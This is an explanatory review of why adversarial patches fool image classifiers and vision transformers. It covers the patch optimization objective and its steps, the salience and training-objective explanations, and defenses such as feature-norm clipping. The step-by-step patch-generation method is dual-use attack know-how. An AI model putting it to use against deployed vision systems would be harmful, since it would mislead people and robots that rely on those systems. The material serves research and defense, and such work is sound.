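# Why adversarial patches fool image classifiers: the competing explanations and their evidence

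## What an adversarial patch is and what has to be explained

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker replaces with a computed pattern to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The pattern can be a block of pixels pasted into a file or a printed sticker placed on a table. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack and illustrated it with two photographs. The first shows a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a widely used image classifier, labels it "banana" with 97% confidence. The second shows the same table with the banana still there and a colorful sticker added, and VGG16 labels it "toaster" with 99% confidence.

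Researchers disagree about why a classifier labels an image "toaster" when a person sees a banana and an odd sticker. The attack has spread beyond classifiers. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) deals with patches that disrupt vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions.

### From pixels to an answer

A digital color image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. The classifiers in most patch experiments were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 classes, including "banana" and "toaster".

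Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, set out the design that many of these networks share. A stack of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, turns the image into a coarser grid. Each cell of that grid holds a feature vector, the list of numbers by which the network describes that location. (A feature is a pattern in the input that the network computes and uses as evidence for a class. A curved yellow edge might be one, though many features have no such tidy name.) The network averages the feature vectors of all the cells into a single vector $\mathbf{h}$ for the whole image. The last layer holds a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_c$ for each class $c$ and computes

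$$z_c = \mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

This number is the logit, the raw score of the class. It is high when $\mathbf{h}$ points in the direction that the network associates with that class. Often $\mathbf{h}$ has fewer dimensions than there are classes. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 logits from a vector of 512 numbers.

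A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Because the class probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of one class lowers the total for the others. In an invented example, a photograph gives "banana" a logit of 10 and "toaster" a logit of 4, with everything else negligible. Softmax then gives the banana 99.8%. If something added to the photograph raises the toaster's logit to 15 and leaves the banana's at 10, the toaster gets 99.3% and the banana 0.7%. An attacker can therefore change the classification by raising the toaster's logit, without hiding the banana.

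Two details of the design are relevant to how a small region can have such a large effect. First, averaging the feature vectors and then computing logits gives the same result as computing logits in every cell and averaging those, and a plain average doesn't limit how much one cell can contribute. Second, each cell depends on far more of the image than its own location. In ResNet-50, Xiang and colleagues note, each cell depends on a window of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the usual 224-by-224 input. A patch in one corner can therefore affect cells on the other side, although its influence on a cell drops steeply with distance from the center of that cell's window.

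### How an attacker uses the gradient

Training sets the weights. For each labeled photograph, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If that probability is 97%, the loss is 0.03, and if it is 1%, the loss is 4.6. The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which describes how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next photographs.

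The same calculation works on pixels. An attacker with a copy of the trained network can keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how to change each pixel to raise or lower the loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes both uses. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer and so raises the loss on the correct label, in effect "undoing training". In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class, called the target class, and lowers the loss on it as if it were the correct label.

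Most research on such attacks has dealt with small perturbations spread over the whole image. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, so the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$ satisfy $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. A common limit is 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. In the best-known example, which Wiyatno and colleagues reproduce, such a perturbation changes the GoogLeNet network's classification from "panda" to "gibbon", although the two images look alike to a person.

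A patch swaps the limit on each pixel for a limit on area. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, give the general form, which with $p$ for the content of the patch reads

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

Here $m$ is a mask, equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch $p$ completely replaces the part of the photograph it covers, leaves the rest unchanged, and may take any valid pixel value. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022), a set of ready-made patches for testing classifiers, uses squares of 50 by 50 pixels on images of 224 by 224, or about 5% of the area. One of these patches can therefore set about 5% of the pixels to any value, whereas a typical small perturbation shifts all of the pixels by at most 3% of their range.

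The same theory may not explain both adversarial patches and small perturbations, because a patch, unlike a small perturbation, has room for a visible picture of something. Much of the general theory of these errors rests on experiments with small perturbations only, so applying it to patches requires separate evidence.

### The patch objective

Brown and colleagues wanted a universal patch, one that works on many images and at many positions. They couldn't optimize the pattern for a single photograph, because a pattern made that way usually fails when anything moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) had addressed the same problem for perturbations meant to be inconspicuous, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, expectation over transformation, maximizes the average log probability of the target class over a range of conditions, such as different rotations, sizes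 and lighting, whereas earlier attacks had maximized it for one fixed view. They used it to color a 3D-printed turtle. Of 100 photographs of the turtle from different viewpoints, the Inception-v3 network classified 82 as a rifle and 2 as a turtle.

The turtle's coloring still had to stay close to the original. Brown and colleagues dropped that requirement and added an average over background photographs:

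$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(c^{*} \mid A(p, x, t, l))\big]$$

The operator $A$ applies a transformation $t$ (a rotation and a change of size) to the patch $p$ and pastes it into the photograph $x$ at location $l$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random photographs, transformations and locations. The patch $p^{*}$ maximizes the average log probability of the target class $c^{*}$.

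No computer can average over every photograph and position, so the program samples. The code that Brown and colleagues released starts from a uniform gray disc. One step of the optimization then goes like this:

1. Draw a small batch of photographs at random.
2. For each photograph, choose a random size for the patch (from a tenth of the image's width to all of it), a random tilt of up to 22.5 degrees either way, and a random position. Paste the patch in.
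3. Run the pictures through the network and compute the cross-entropy loss as if the correct label for every one of them were "toaster".
4. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the pixels of the patch. The photographs and the weights stay fixed.
5. Move the patch a step in the direction that lowers the loss. Clip any values outside the range of a real pixel when pasting the patch in again.

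The code makes a patch for one network in 500 such steps. In a logged run against Xception, the loss began at 10.0, which corresponds to a toaster probability of about 1 in 23,000. After 400 steps the loss was 0.7, a probability of about one in two. At step 450 the loss was back up to 2.4, presumably because some batches happen to contain very small patches.

The photographs in the objective serve as backgrounds, and the target class enters only as a label, so the procedure needs no picture of a toaster. Pintor and colleagues went further and deliberately left images of the target class out of their backgrounds. Anything a toaster patch has in common with toasters therefore comes from the network. The BBC's 2018 news story, *Psychedelic toasters fool image recognition tech*, wrongly described the team as "sampling hundreds of photographs of the appliance".

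Step 4 requires access to the inside of the network, which makes this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access. Wiyatno and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who can still observe the network's outputs. Brown and colleagues gave the attacker less access in their black-box test. They optimized the patch on other networks and only then tried it on one they had not used in the optimization. Success on a network other than the one an attacker optimized on is called transfer.

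### Optimized patches against a picture of a toaster

Brown and colleagues ran their main test digitally on five ImageNet networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. For the white-box attacks, they optimized patches either on a single network or on all five together. For the black-box attack, they optimized a patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth. The control was a picture of a real toaster. At each patch size, they pasted the patch or the toaster picture at random positions into 400 randomly chosen images and counted how often the network classified the image as a toaster.

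The results appear as curves, without a table. According to the blog review *Adversarial patch* (2018), the white-box patches are already very successful at 10% of the image's size. The picture of the toaster did far worse, even when it was larger.

Short demonstration runs in the released code compare patches with a picture of a real toaster. Each is shown as a disc half as wide as the image, covering about a fifth of it. A patch made for Xception succeeded on 15 of 16 images, and a patch made using four other networks succeeded on 14 of 16 with VGG19. The real toaster picture, tried on Inception-v3, succeeded on 1 of 16, and "toaster" was among the network's top five answers on only 6. On one of the failures, Inception-v3 gave "unicycle" a probability of 94%. These runs are weak evidence by themselves because each used only 16 images and a different network, and the test images came from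 the same small pool as the training images. But their results are in the same direction as those of the 400-image test.

Adversarial patches also work for target classes other than the toaster. In *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019), Gittings and colleagues tested patches for ten random target classes, optimizing each patch on 999 images, one from every other ImageNet class. Their patches performed about as well as those made by the method of Brown and colleagues, and better than a large pasted picture of the target class.

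### What an explanation has to cover

Any account of why patches work has to fit six facts.

1. A small area is enough. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with a patch of 3% of the pixels and got a wrong answer on 99.9% of ImageNet images. They counted any wrong answer as a success, and forcing a particular class seems to take more room. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports targeted success on a ResNet that rises with patch size and comes close to 100% from 64 by 64 pixels upward.
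2. The patch does not depend on the scene. Pintor and colleagues optimized each of their patches on only 20 photographs and three networks, then pasted it into 5,000 other images. The target class came out as the top answer on 61% of them for SqueezeNet, 43% for ResNet-18 and 26% for AlexNet.
3. The attacker can choose the target. The ten patches in that set aim at classes as unlike each other as "banana", "sock", "electric guitar" and "soap dispenser".
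4. An optimized patch beats a real picture of the target. If the classifier were just recognizing a toaster on the sticker, a photograph of a toaster ought to do at least as well.
5. The effect survives printing. The sticker on the table came from a standard color printer, and a camera then photographed it under ordinary conditions. Brown and colleagues had optimized for changes of position, size and angle, and had made no allowance for what a printer does to colors.
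6. Transfer is partial. On networks that had no part in the optimization, the patches of Pintor and colleagues produced the target class on 9% of images for GoogLeNet and 2% for MobileNet. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tried the same patches on more networks and got 12% for VGG-16 and 0.7% for ViT-B/16, a network built on a different principle (attention instead of convolution). VGG-16's accuracy nevertheless fell from 78% to 46%, so a patch can often upset an unfamiliar network without steering it to the target.

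Researchers have offered four explanations. Brown and colleagues proposed the salience explanation, that the patch influences the classifier's answer more strongly than real objects do. They linked it to the training-objective explanation, that a classifier learns to settle on one item and ignore the rest because each training photograph has one correct label. The feature-reliance explanation, which goes back to work on small perturbations by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that the attack supplies patterns the classifier uses because they predict the class in ordinary photographs, whether or not people notice them. The model-flaw explanation attributes the error to how a particular network stores what it learned, and it has two versions. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) describe blind spots in one set of weights, which they call "adversarial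 bugs". Stevinson and colleagues blame superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, which makes the features overlap and interfere.

These explanations can be true together. A patch might be salient because it is dense with features that the classifier uses, and training with one label per image might let it override the rest of the image. The explanations differ more sharply over what the patch contains. If feature reliance is right, a toaster patch contains something associated with toasters in the training photographs, and other networks trained on those photographs should respond to it too. If the patch exploits a blind spot in one network's weights, there is no reason to expect other networks to respond. Superposition falls in between, since Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which can also make attacks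 transfer. Their experiments, like those of Crawford and colleagues, used small perturbations, not patches.

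## The salience explanation: the patch outweighs the real objects

Brown and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial Patch* that the patch works "by producing inputs much more salient than objects in the real world". On this view, the banana still affects the network's output, but the patch affects it more, so the network answers "toaster".

Brown and colleagues did not measure salience, and without a separate measure, saying "the patch is more salient" comes close to repeating that the patch determines the classifier's output. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) still draws the same lesson from Brown's results, that networks "overprioritize local salient features". To test this claim, researchers need a quantity inside the network that they can measure separately from its output. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021)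 proposed the length, or norm, of the feature vectors at the patch's location.

### Why a few long vectors can decide the average

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid of ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells. The network averages the vectors in these 49 cells with equal weight, so a long vector shifts the average more than a short one. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each vector has two numbers, the first supporting "banana" and the second "toaster". If 45 cells hold (1, 0) and the four near a patch hold (0, 20), the average is (0.92, 1.63), and "toaster" wins even though only 4 of the 49 cells favor it. If those four vectors had length 1, the average would be (0.92, 0.08) and "banana" would win.

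The evidence for the banana is still in the grid in both cases. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, examined how often this happens with ordinary photographs by applying a classifier's last layer to each cell separately. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify, ResNet-50 classified 7% of the images correctly, but at least one cell gave the correct class for 39%. One correct cell is a lenient standard, and these images contained no patches. Still, the result shows that averaging can lose evidence the network has found for an object, as in the salience explanation.

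### Why the patch mainly affects nearby cells

The averaging argument works only if the patch produces a few very long vectors. It isn't obvious that a patch would do this, because ResNet-50's windows are so large that one patch could in principle change all 49 vectors a little instead.

The pixels in a unit's receptive field, the window of the image that can affect its output, have very unequal influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed why with a stack of layers that each add up two neighboring numbers. After four layers, an output depends on five inputs, and the number of paths from each input to the output is 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. After 20 layers, it depends on 21 inputs, and the middle one has 184,756 paths to the output while the outermost two have one each. As more layers are added, the distribution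 of path counts approaches a Gaussian.

Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. In a network with $n$ layers, its width grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, while the full window grows in proportion to $n$, so deeper networks use a smaller fraction of their windows. The proof makes strong assumptions, including that weights have the same statistics on every layer and that gradients are independent of the weights. In simulations with random weights, the width grew as the 0.56th power of depth, close to the predicted 0.5. Training widens the field, so the bell curve is only an approximation for a trained network.

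Yu and colleagues used this curve to estimate what a patch does to each cell. The change in a feature exactly equals the pixel changes multiplied by the average gradient along a straight line from the clean image to the patched one. They then replaced the average gradient with the effective receptive field. Since the pixels change only inside the patch, the estimated effect is a bump centered on the patch. The replacement is the weak step, because the curve describes average behavior on ordinary images, while the attacker has searched for a pattern with an unusually strong effect. Still, their measurements in ResNet-50 agreed with the estimate, as the change in the feature vectors fell off from the center of the patch in a rough bell shape.

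### How long the vectors have to be

The same analysis gives a minimum length. Let $\mathbf{f}_i$ be the feature vector of cell $i$ in the clean image, $\mathbf{d}_i$ the change that the patch causes there, and $N$ the number of cells. Let $\mathbf{w}_t$ and $\mathbf{w}_s$ be the weight vectors of the target class and of the original class. Leaving out the small constant that the last layer adds to each logit, the patch succeeds when

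$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{d}_i)\cdot\mathbf{w}_t \;>\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{d}_i)\cdot\mathbf{w}_s$$

Three simplifications turn this into a statement about lengths.

1. The clean image contains almost no evidence for the target class, so the terms $\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_t$ drop out. The condition becomes $\sum_i \mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{w}_t-\mathbf{w}_s) > \sum_i \mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_s$.
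2. The two weight vectors are perpendicular, and $\mathbf{w}_t$ is no longer than $\mathbf{w}_s$. Their difference is then at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as $\mathbf{w}_s$, and the patch achieves the most when all its changes point exactly along that difference.
3. Training has lined up every clean vector perfectly with $\mathbf{w}_s$.

What remains is

$$\sqrt{2}\,\sum_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\| \;>\; \sum_i \|\mathbf{f}_i\|$$

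The changes must add up to at least 71% of the total length of the clean vectors, wherever in the grid they fall. If the most affected cell receives a share $s$ of the total change, then

$$R \;=\; \frac{\max_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\|}{\operatorname{mean}_i \|\mathbf{f}_i\|} \;>\; \frac{N s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On a 7-by-7 grid where $k$ cells share the effect equally, $s$ is $1/k$ and each change must exceed $49/(k\sqrt{2})$ times the mean clean length. That multiple is 6.9 for 5 cells, 2.2 for 16, and 0.71 for all 49. A small perturbation spread over the whole image can therefore change the answer without making any vector unusually long. Yu and colleagues expect long vectors only when the attacker's changes are localized.

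This "lower bound" is really an estimate, because its simplifications err in opposite directions. The second makes the requirement too low by giving the patch the best possible direction, while the third makes it too high by assuming that the clean image is perfectly aligned. Clean images are not perfectly aligned: Xiang and colleagues found that 60% of ResNet-50's cells, taken individually, give the wrong class on clean ImageNet photographs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that networks don't reach either limit, but defend the estimate on the grounds that it agrees well with measurements.

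### Measurements on ResNet-50

For the measurement, they pasted patches covering 5% of the image at random positions in ImageNet photographs. They made the patches with LaVAN, a variant of the attack that raises the target's logit while lowering the original class's. The effective receptive field had a measured radius of 71 pixels, which gives an estimated bound of 2.2, as in the example with 16 cells. The ratio $R$ exceeded this bound on 99.2% of the test images. The longest vectors in patched images were also clearly longer than the longest in clean ones. Since the clean photographs are full of real objects, this fairly directly supports Brown's comparison with "objects in the real world".

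The effect grows through the network. The average ratio was 1.05, 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 at the ends of ResNet-50's four main stages. Yu and colleagues based these figures on the average change at the center of the patch instead of the maximum, because the early grids are noisy. A ratio near 1 is unremarkable, since replacing part of a photograph with almost anything changes the features there by about their usual length. Later layers amplify the patch, so its effectiveness depends on something those layers respond to, and a very bright or high-contrast sticker would not be enough by itself.

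Other measurements also show large values, but they suggest that the patch affects more than a few decisive cells. In their attack with 3% patches, Xiang and colleagues also found extremely high local evidence for the wrong class. But the proportion of cells giving a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, a difference of 12 cells in a 7-by-7 grid, although the patch covers an area of only about one and a half cells. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the rise was 41 percentage points. The patch therefore succeeds partly by affecting many cells, and large receptive fields help it as much as averaging does. *SpaNN* (2025), a method for detecting patches, relies on the localized part of the effect. In ResNet-50's feature maps for 3,334 ImageNet photographs, the number and spacing of clusters of strong activations differed noticeably between clean images and images with one, two or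 four patches.

### Shortening the vectors

If long vectors let the patch win, shortening them should restore the correct answer. Yu and colleagues tried this with feature norm clipping, an operation that replaces each feature vector with

$$\mathbf{g}_i = \mathbf{f}_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\alpha\,\operatorname{mean}_j\|\mathbf{f}_j\|}{\|\mathbf{f}_i\|}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1.1$, clipping limits each vector's length to 1.1 times the average length before clipping and leaves its direction unchanged. The researchers inserted this operation after each block of an already trained network, then ran the training data through once more to update the network's normalization statistics. The attacker knew about the defense and optimized new patches against the clipped network. The table shows accuracy before and after clipping, with "toaster" as the target class on ImageNet and "dog" on CIFAR-10,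 a set of small images in ten classes.

| Network and data | Clean images | Patches by Brown's method | LaVAN patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% → 73.3% | 0.3% → 59.6% | 0.3% → 59.5% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 77.9% → 74.3% | 0.4% → 59.6% | 0.3% → 59.0% |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 71.6% → 65.5% | 4.7% → 49.5% | 4.8% → 48.9% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% → 92.7% | 28.1% → 54.7% | 27.2% → 54.9% |

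This is the best evidence for the mechanism, because it comes from an intervention and clipping doesn't change the direction of any vector. The theory also predicts that clipping should work less well against long, thin patches, which spread their effect over more of the grid and so don't need vectors as long in any one cell. Accuracy was 58.3% with square patches, 58.1% with patches twice as wide as high, and 55.4% with patches four times as wide as high. The differences are small but in the predicted direction.

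The success of clipping is much weaker evidence about why a patch produces long vectors. Any rule that limits how much one region can contribute should weaken a localized attack, whether the patch is made of toaster features or exploits a blind spot. PatchGuard, a defense by Xiang and colleagues, works on a related principle and would also weaken both kinds of patch. It masks cells with suspiciously high evidence. On CIFAR-10 it did just as well as clipping, with 54.6% against Brown's method and 54.9% against LaVAN. On ImageNet it did much worse, with 34% for ResNet-50 against Brown's method.

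Clipping may also make the attack harder to carry out without making it impossible. It shrinks the gradient that reaches the patch through a clipped vector, and the attacker needs that gradient to improve the pattern. A better optimizer might lower accuracy further.

Clipping also doesn't stop every patch. Even with clipping, ResNet-50 gets 14 percentage points fewer images right with a patch than without. Some of these errors may occur because the patch covers the object, but in others the patch still outweighs it. Yu and colleagues show a photograph of chocolate sauce that the clipped network gets wrong, probably because the sauce has little texture and so produces short vectors.

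They also report a result they could not explain. Their derivation assumes a universal patch, whose effect hardly depends on the photograph. When they optimized patches for a single photograph instead, clipping still kept accuracy at 50.6%, compared with 58.3% for universal patches. Clipping probably still worked because the averaging argument does not require a universal patch. The inequality between total lengths holds for one image as well as for many, and only the estimate of how the effect spreads over the grid uses the assumption.

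### Attention in vision transformers

Vision transformers combine information from different parts of the image in another way. They cut the image into tiles, usually of 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each tile into a vector called a token. (The literature calls the tiles "patches" too, whether or not anyone has attacked them.) In many of these networks an extra class token collects the evidence for the final answer. In each layer the network computes three vectors from every token $i$: a query $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$. It then gives the token a weighted average of all the values:

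$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the keys. The weights $a_{ij}$ are the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$.

A convolutional network with average pooling gives each cell a fixed weight, so a patch can gain influence only by changing the values in the cells. In a transformer, the weights depend on the image, so a patch can increase its own weight. If 196 tokens all score equally, each gets 0.5% of the attention, but if one token's key scores 10 higher than the rest, that token gets 99%. A patch that produces such a key for most queries replaces nearly everything the other tokens would have contributed.

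Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, argue that the salience explanation holds for transformers. They compared DeiT-small, a vision transformer, with a ResNet-50 of similar size trained in the same way. An adversarial patch covering a single tile, 0.5% of the image, fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. But DeiT-small handled ordinary corruption, such as noise or blur, better than ResNet-50 did. With 32 of the 196 tiles corrupted, it failed on 1.8% of images, compared with 3.7% for ResNet-50. Maps of DeiT's attention suggest a reason for both results. The network gave corrupted tiles less attention than usual and adversarial tiles more. In the ResNets, saliency maps hardly changed when a patch was added, which is a problem for the salience explanation because it was first proposed for networks of that kind.

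Attention maps can't show whether the shift in attention causes the error or merely accompanies it, but two comparisons by Gu and colleagues offer some evidence. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into tiles but has no attention, and one adversarial tile fooled it on only 31% of images, about the same rate as ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was as robust as the convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues also intervened on attention directly by dividing DeiT's attention scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax, which made it harder for any single token to dominate. DeiT became more robust and lost little accuracy on clean images.

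Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, agree that attention is a weakness but doubt that ordinary attacks exploit it much. The gradient of the loss reaches the patch through both the values and the attention weights. In the ViT and DeiT models they examined, the gradient through the weights was typically about one-twentieth as large as the gradient through the values. An ordinary attack should therefore mainly strengthen what the patch's token contributes and treat the attention weights as nearly fixed, much as in a convolutional network. However, they measured this on a single clean image, and Gu and colleagues ran their attack for 10,000 steps. Small changes at each step could still add up to a large shift in attention.

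Lovisotto and colleagues then designed an attack, Attention-Fool, that explicitly optimizes the patch for a high score between its key and the other tokens' queries. It works because queries and keys in trained transformers tend to form two separate clusters, so moving one key toward the query cluster makes it the best match for nearly every query. Training also gives the network weights that greatly amplify changes in a token. In the first layer of ViT-B, the matrix that compares queries with keys can stretch a vector by a factor of 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

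How much the attack gains from targeting attention depends on the network. The attack used one tile in the corner of the image, and any wrong answer counted as a success. For ViT-B at a higher resolution, where the tile covers only 0.17% of the image, accuracy was 13.2% with the ordinary loss and 1.9% when the attack also targeted the class token's attention. For DeiT-B at the same resolution, accuracy fell only from 41.7% to 40.6%. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also reports a modest effect for DeiT-B at standard resolution, where the ordinary loss had already caused most of the drop in accuracy and adding a reward for drawing attention lowered it from 22.1% to 19.0%.

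A second experiment by Fu and colleagues indicates that concentration matters more to transformers than to convolutional networks. They let the attacker change 0.5% of the pixels. When these all had to lie in one tile, accuracy fell to 7.9% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. When they could be anywhere in the image, ResNet-50 did worse, with 0.2% accuracy compared to 3.6% for DeiT-S.

All of these attacks on transformers used patches made for one image, usually at one position. Gu and colleagues found that such a patch fooled DeiT-small on only about 2% of other images, so the results are weak evidence about universal patches like the toaster sticker. The results also don't extend to every kind of attention. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes these patches as creating a "sink" that draws attention away from the rest of the image, and notes that the method is specific to attention computed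 over the whole image, which fits the result for Swin. It also introduces an attack on the attention of object detectors that uses a small perturbation instead of a patch, so attention can be disrupted without a patch.

### Why the vectors point to the target class

The class the network reports depends on the vectors' direction, not just on their length or share of attention. Yu and colleagues assume in their derivation that the changes point as far as possible toward the target's weights and away from those of the original class. If the alignment were weaker, so that the factor $\sqrt{2}$ shrank to 0.5, the required ratio would rise from 2.2 to 6.1 with the effect spread over 16 cells. With no alignment, no length would be enough. The derivation shows that a successful localized patch should produce long vectors, but it doesn't show that such a patch has to exist or what it would look like.

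Transformers form tokens with very large norms even without an attacker, usually in parts of the background that contain little information, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) reports that in DINOv2, a large vision transformer, the norms of such tokens begin to grow in layer 18 and the tokens take a disproportionate share of the class token's attention. These networks still work well, so a token can be salient by both norm and attention without making the answer wrong.

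Attacks on attention show the same gap between distracting a model and making it choose a particular class. Lovisotto and colleagues optimized a patch only to attract attention in one layer of DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer, without using the detector's output. On one version of DETR, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image cut the standard accuracy score from 54 to 2. Capturing attention was enough to make the detector miss objects elsewhere in the image, but nothing in the procedure would steer it toward a particular class such as "toaster". Gu and colleagues found that a one-tile patch fooled DeiT-small 61.5% of the time when any wrong class counted, but 24.9% of the time when they required a particular one.

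The optimization partly explains the direction. The attacker follows the gradient of the target's probability, which favors vectors that are both long and well aligned, and an ordinary network does not limit their length. But the optimizer can only find patterns to which the network already responds. The salience explanation does not cover what the network learned to treat as evidence for toasters, so it cannot explain why some arrangement of pixels produces a stronger "toaster" response than a photograph of a toaster.

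## The training-objective explanation: classifiers are taught to give one answer

A photograph of a kitchen table may show a banana, a notebook and a cup, but in ImageNet it has only one correct label. Brown and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Patch* that a network trained on such labels "must learn to detect the most 'salient' item in the frame", and that the patch exploits this by being more salient than any real object. Lee and Kolter (2019) likewise argue in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that because a classifier gives each image a single class, an attacker can add a high-confidence "deep net toaster" and override the rest.

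If this is right, it explains why one salient region can determine the whole answer. But Brown and colleagues presented it as a belief and ran no experiment to test it. The argument also combines claims about the labels, softmax and what training averages over, and any of these could be true without the others.

### How training produces a single answer

The effect of the labels is visible in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss $L$ with respect to the logits:

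$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = P(k) - y_k$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for every other class. Suppose a photograph labeled "banana" also shows a notebook, and the network gives the banana 60% and the notebook 40%. The gradient is −0.4 for the banana's logit and +0.4 for the notebook's. Training therefore pushes the notebook's logit down as hard as it pushes the banana's up, although the notebook is in the picture. Over many photographs, the network lowers its loss by predicting which object the annotators picked, presumably often the largest or most central one.

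Softmax makes the class probabilities sum to 1, so raising one class's logit lowers the probabilities of the others. Suppose a classifier gives "banana" a logit of 8 for a photograph, and a patch raises the "toaster" logit from 2 to 13. The toaster then gets 99.3% and the banana 0.7%, even though the evidence for the banana hasn't changed. These are the same probabilities as with the logits of 15 and 10 in the earlier example, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

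A classifier with independent yes/no outputs would apply the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to each logit separately. A logit of 8 would then give the banana a probability of 99.97% regardless of the toaster's logit, and the toaster would get 99.9998%. The classifier would still detect the banana, although it would also wrongly detect a toaster.

Replacing softmax in a trained network isn't enough to get this benefit. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so training with softmax doesn't determine what a logit of 8 means by itself. New yes/no outputs would have to be trained, and if each training photograph still had only one label, the network would still learn to answer "no" for the notebook next to the banana. Single labels and softmax are therefore separate causes.

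The remaining part of the argument concerns the average. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the training photographs. A worst-case objective would instead minimize the loss under the most harmful patch:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L(\theta; x, y)\big] \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{p}\, L(\theta; A(p,x), y)\Big]$$

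Ordinary photographs don't contain optimized toaster patches, so a network that fails on every patched image can have the same training loss as one that is unaffected by patches. This is true for any loss function and any kind of output. The absence of patches explains why ordinary training doesn't remove the weakness, but not where the weakness comes from.

### Does the patch add evidence or remove it?

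In the example with logits of 8 and 13, the patch did not change the banana's logit. If real patches lower it, a classifier with yes/no outputs might fail to detect the banana too.

Raising the toaster's logit and lowering the banana's both reduce the attacker's loss. The gradient of that loss follows the same formula, with "toaster" as the label. At the start, the banana's probability is near 1 and the toaster's is near 0, so the gradient is about −1 for the toaster's logit and +1 for the banana's. Lowering the banana's logit by one point therefore reduces the loss about as much as raising the toaster's by one.

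A universal patch should mainly add evidence for its target, while a patch made for one image should also lower the score of the class competing with it. When a universal patch is trained, the target is "toaster" in every batch, but the class to be lowered changes from photograph to photograph, so the pressure to lower scores is spread over up to 999 classes. This is only an inference from the loss, and a universal patch might still lower many classes at once by disturbing features they share.

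The direct measurements of logits come from attacks that use small perturbations. *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update* (2023) reports how logits changed on the CIFAR-10 test set under projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a set limit. The attack substantially lowered the true class's logit in 99.69% of cases and raised the wrong class's logit, while the other logits changed little. On ImageNet, *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) found that the same kind of attack raised the average logit of most classes. Suppression of the true class's logit is thus common when the attacker works on one image at a time, which is when the loss favors it most.

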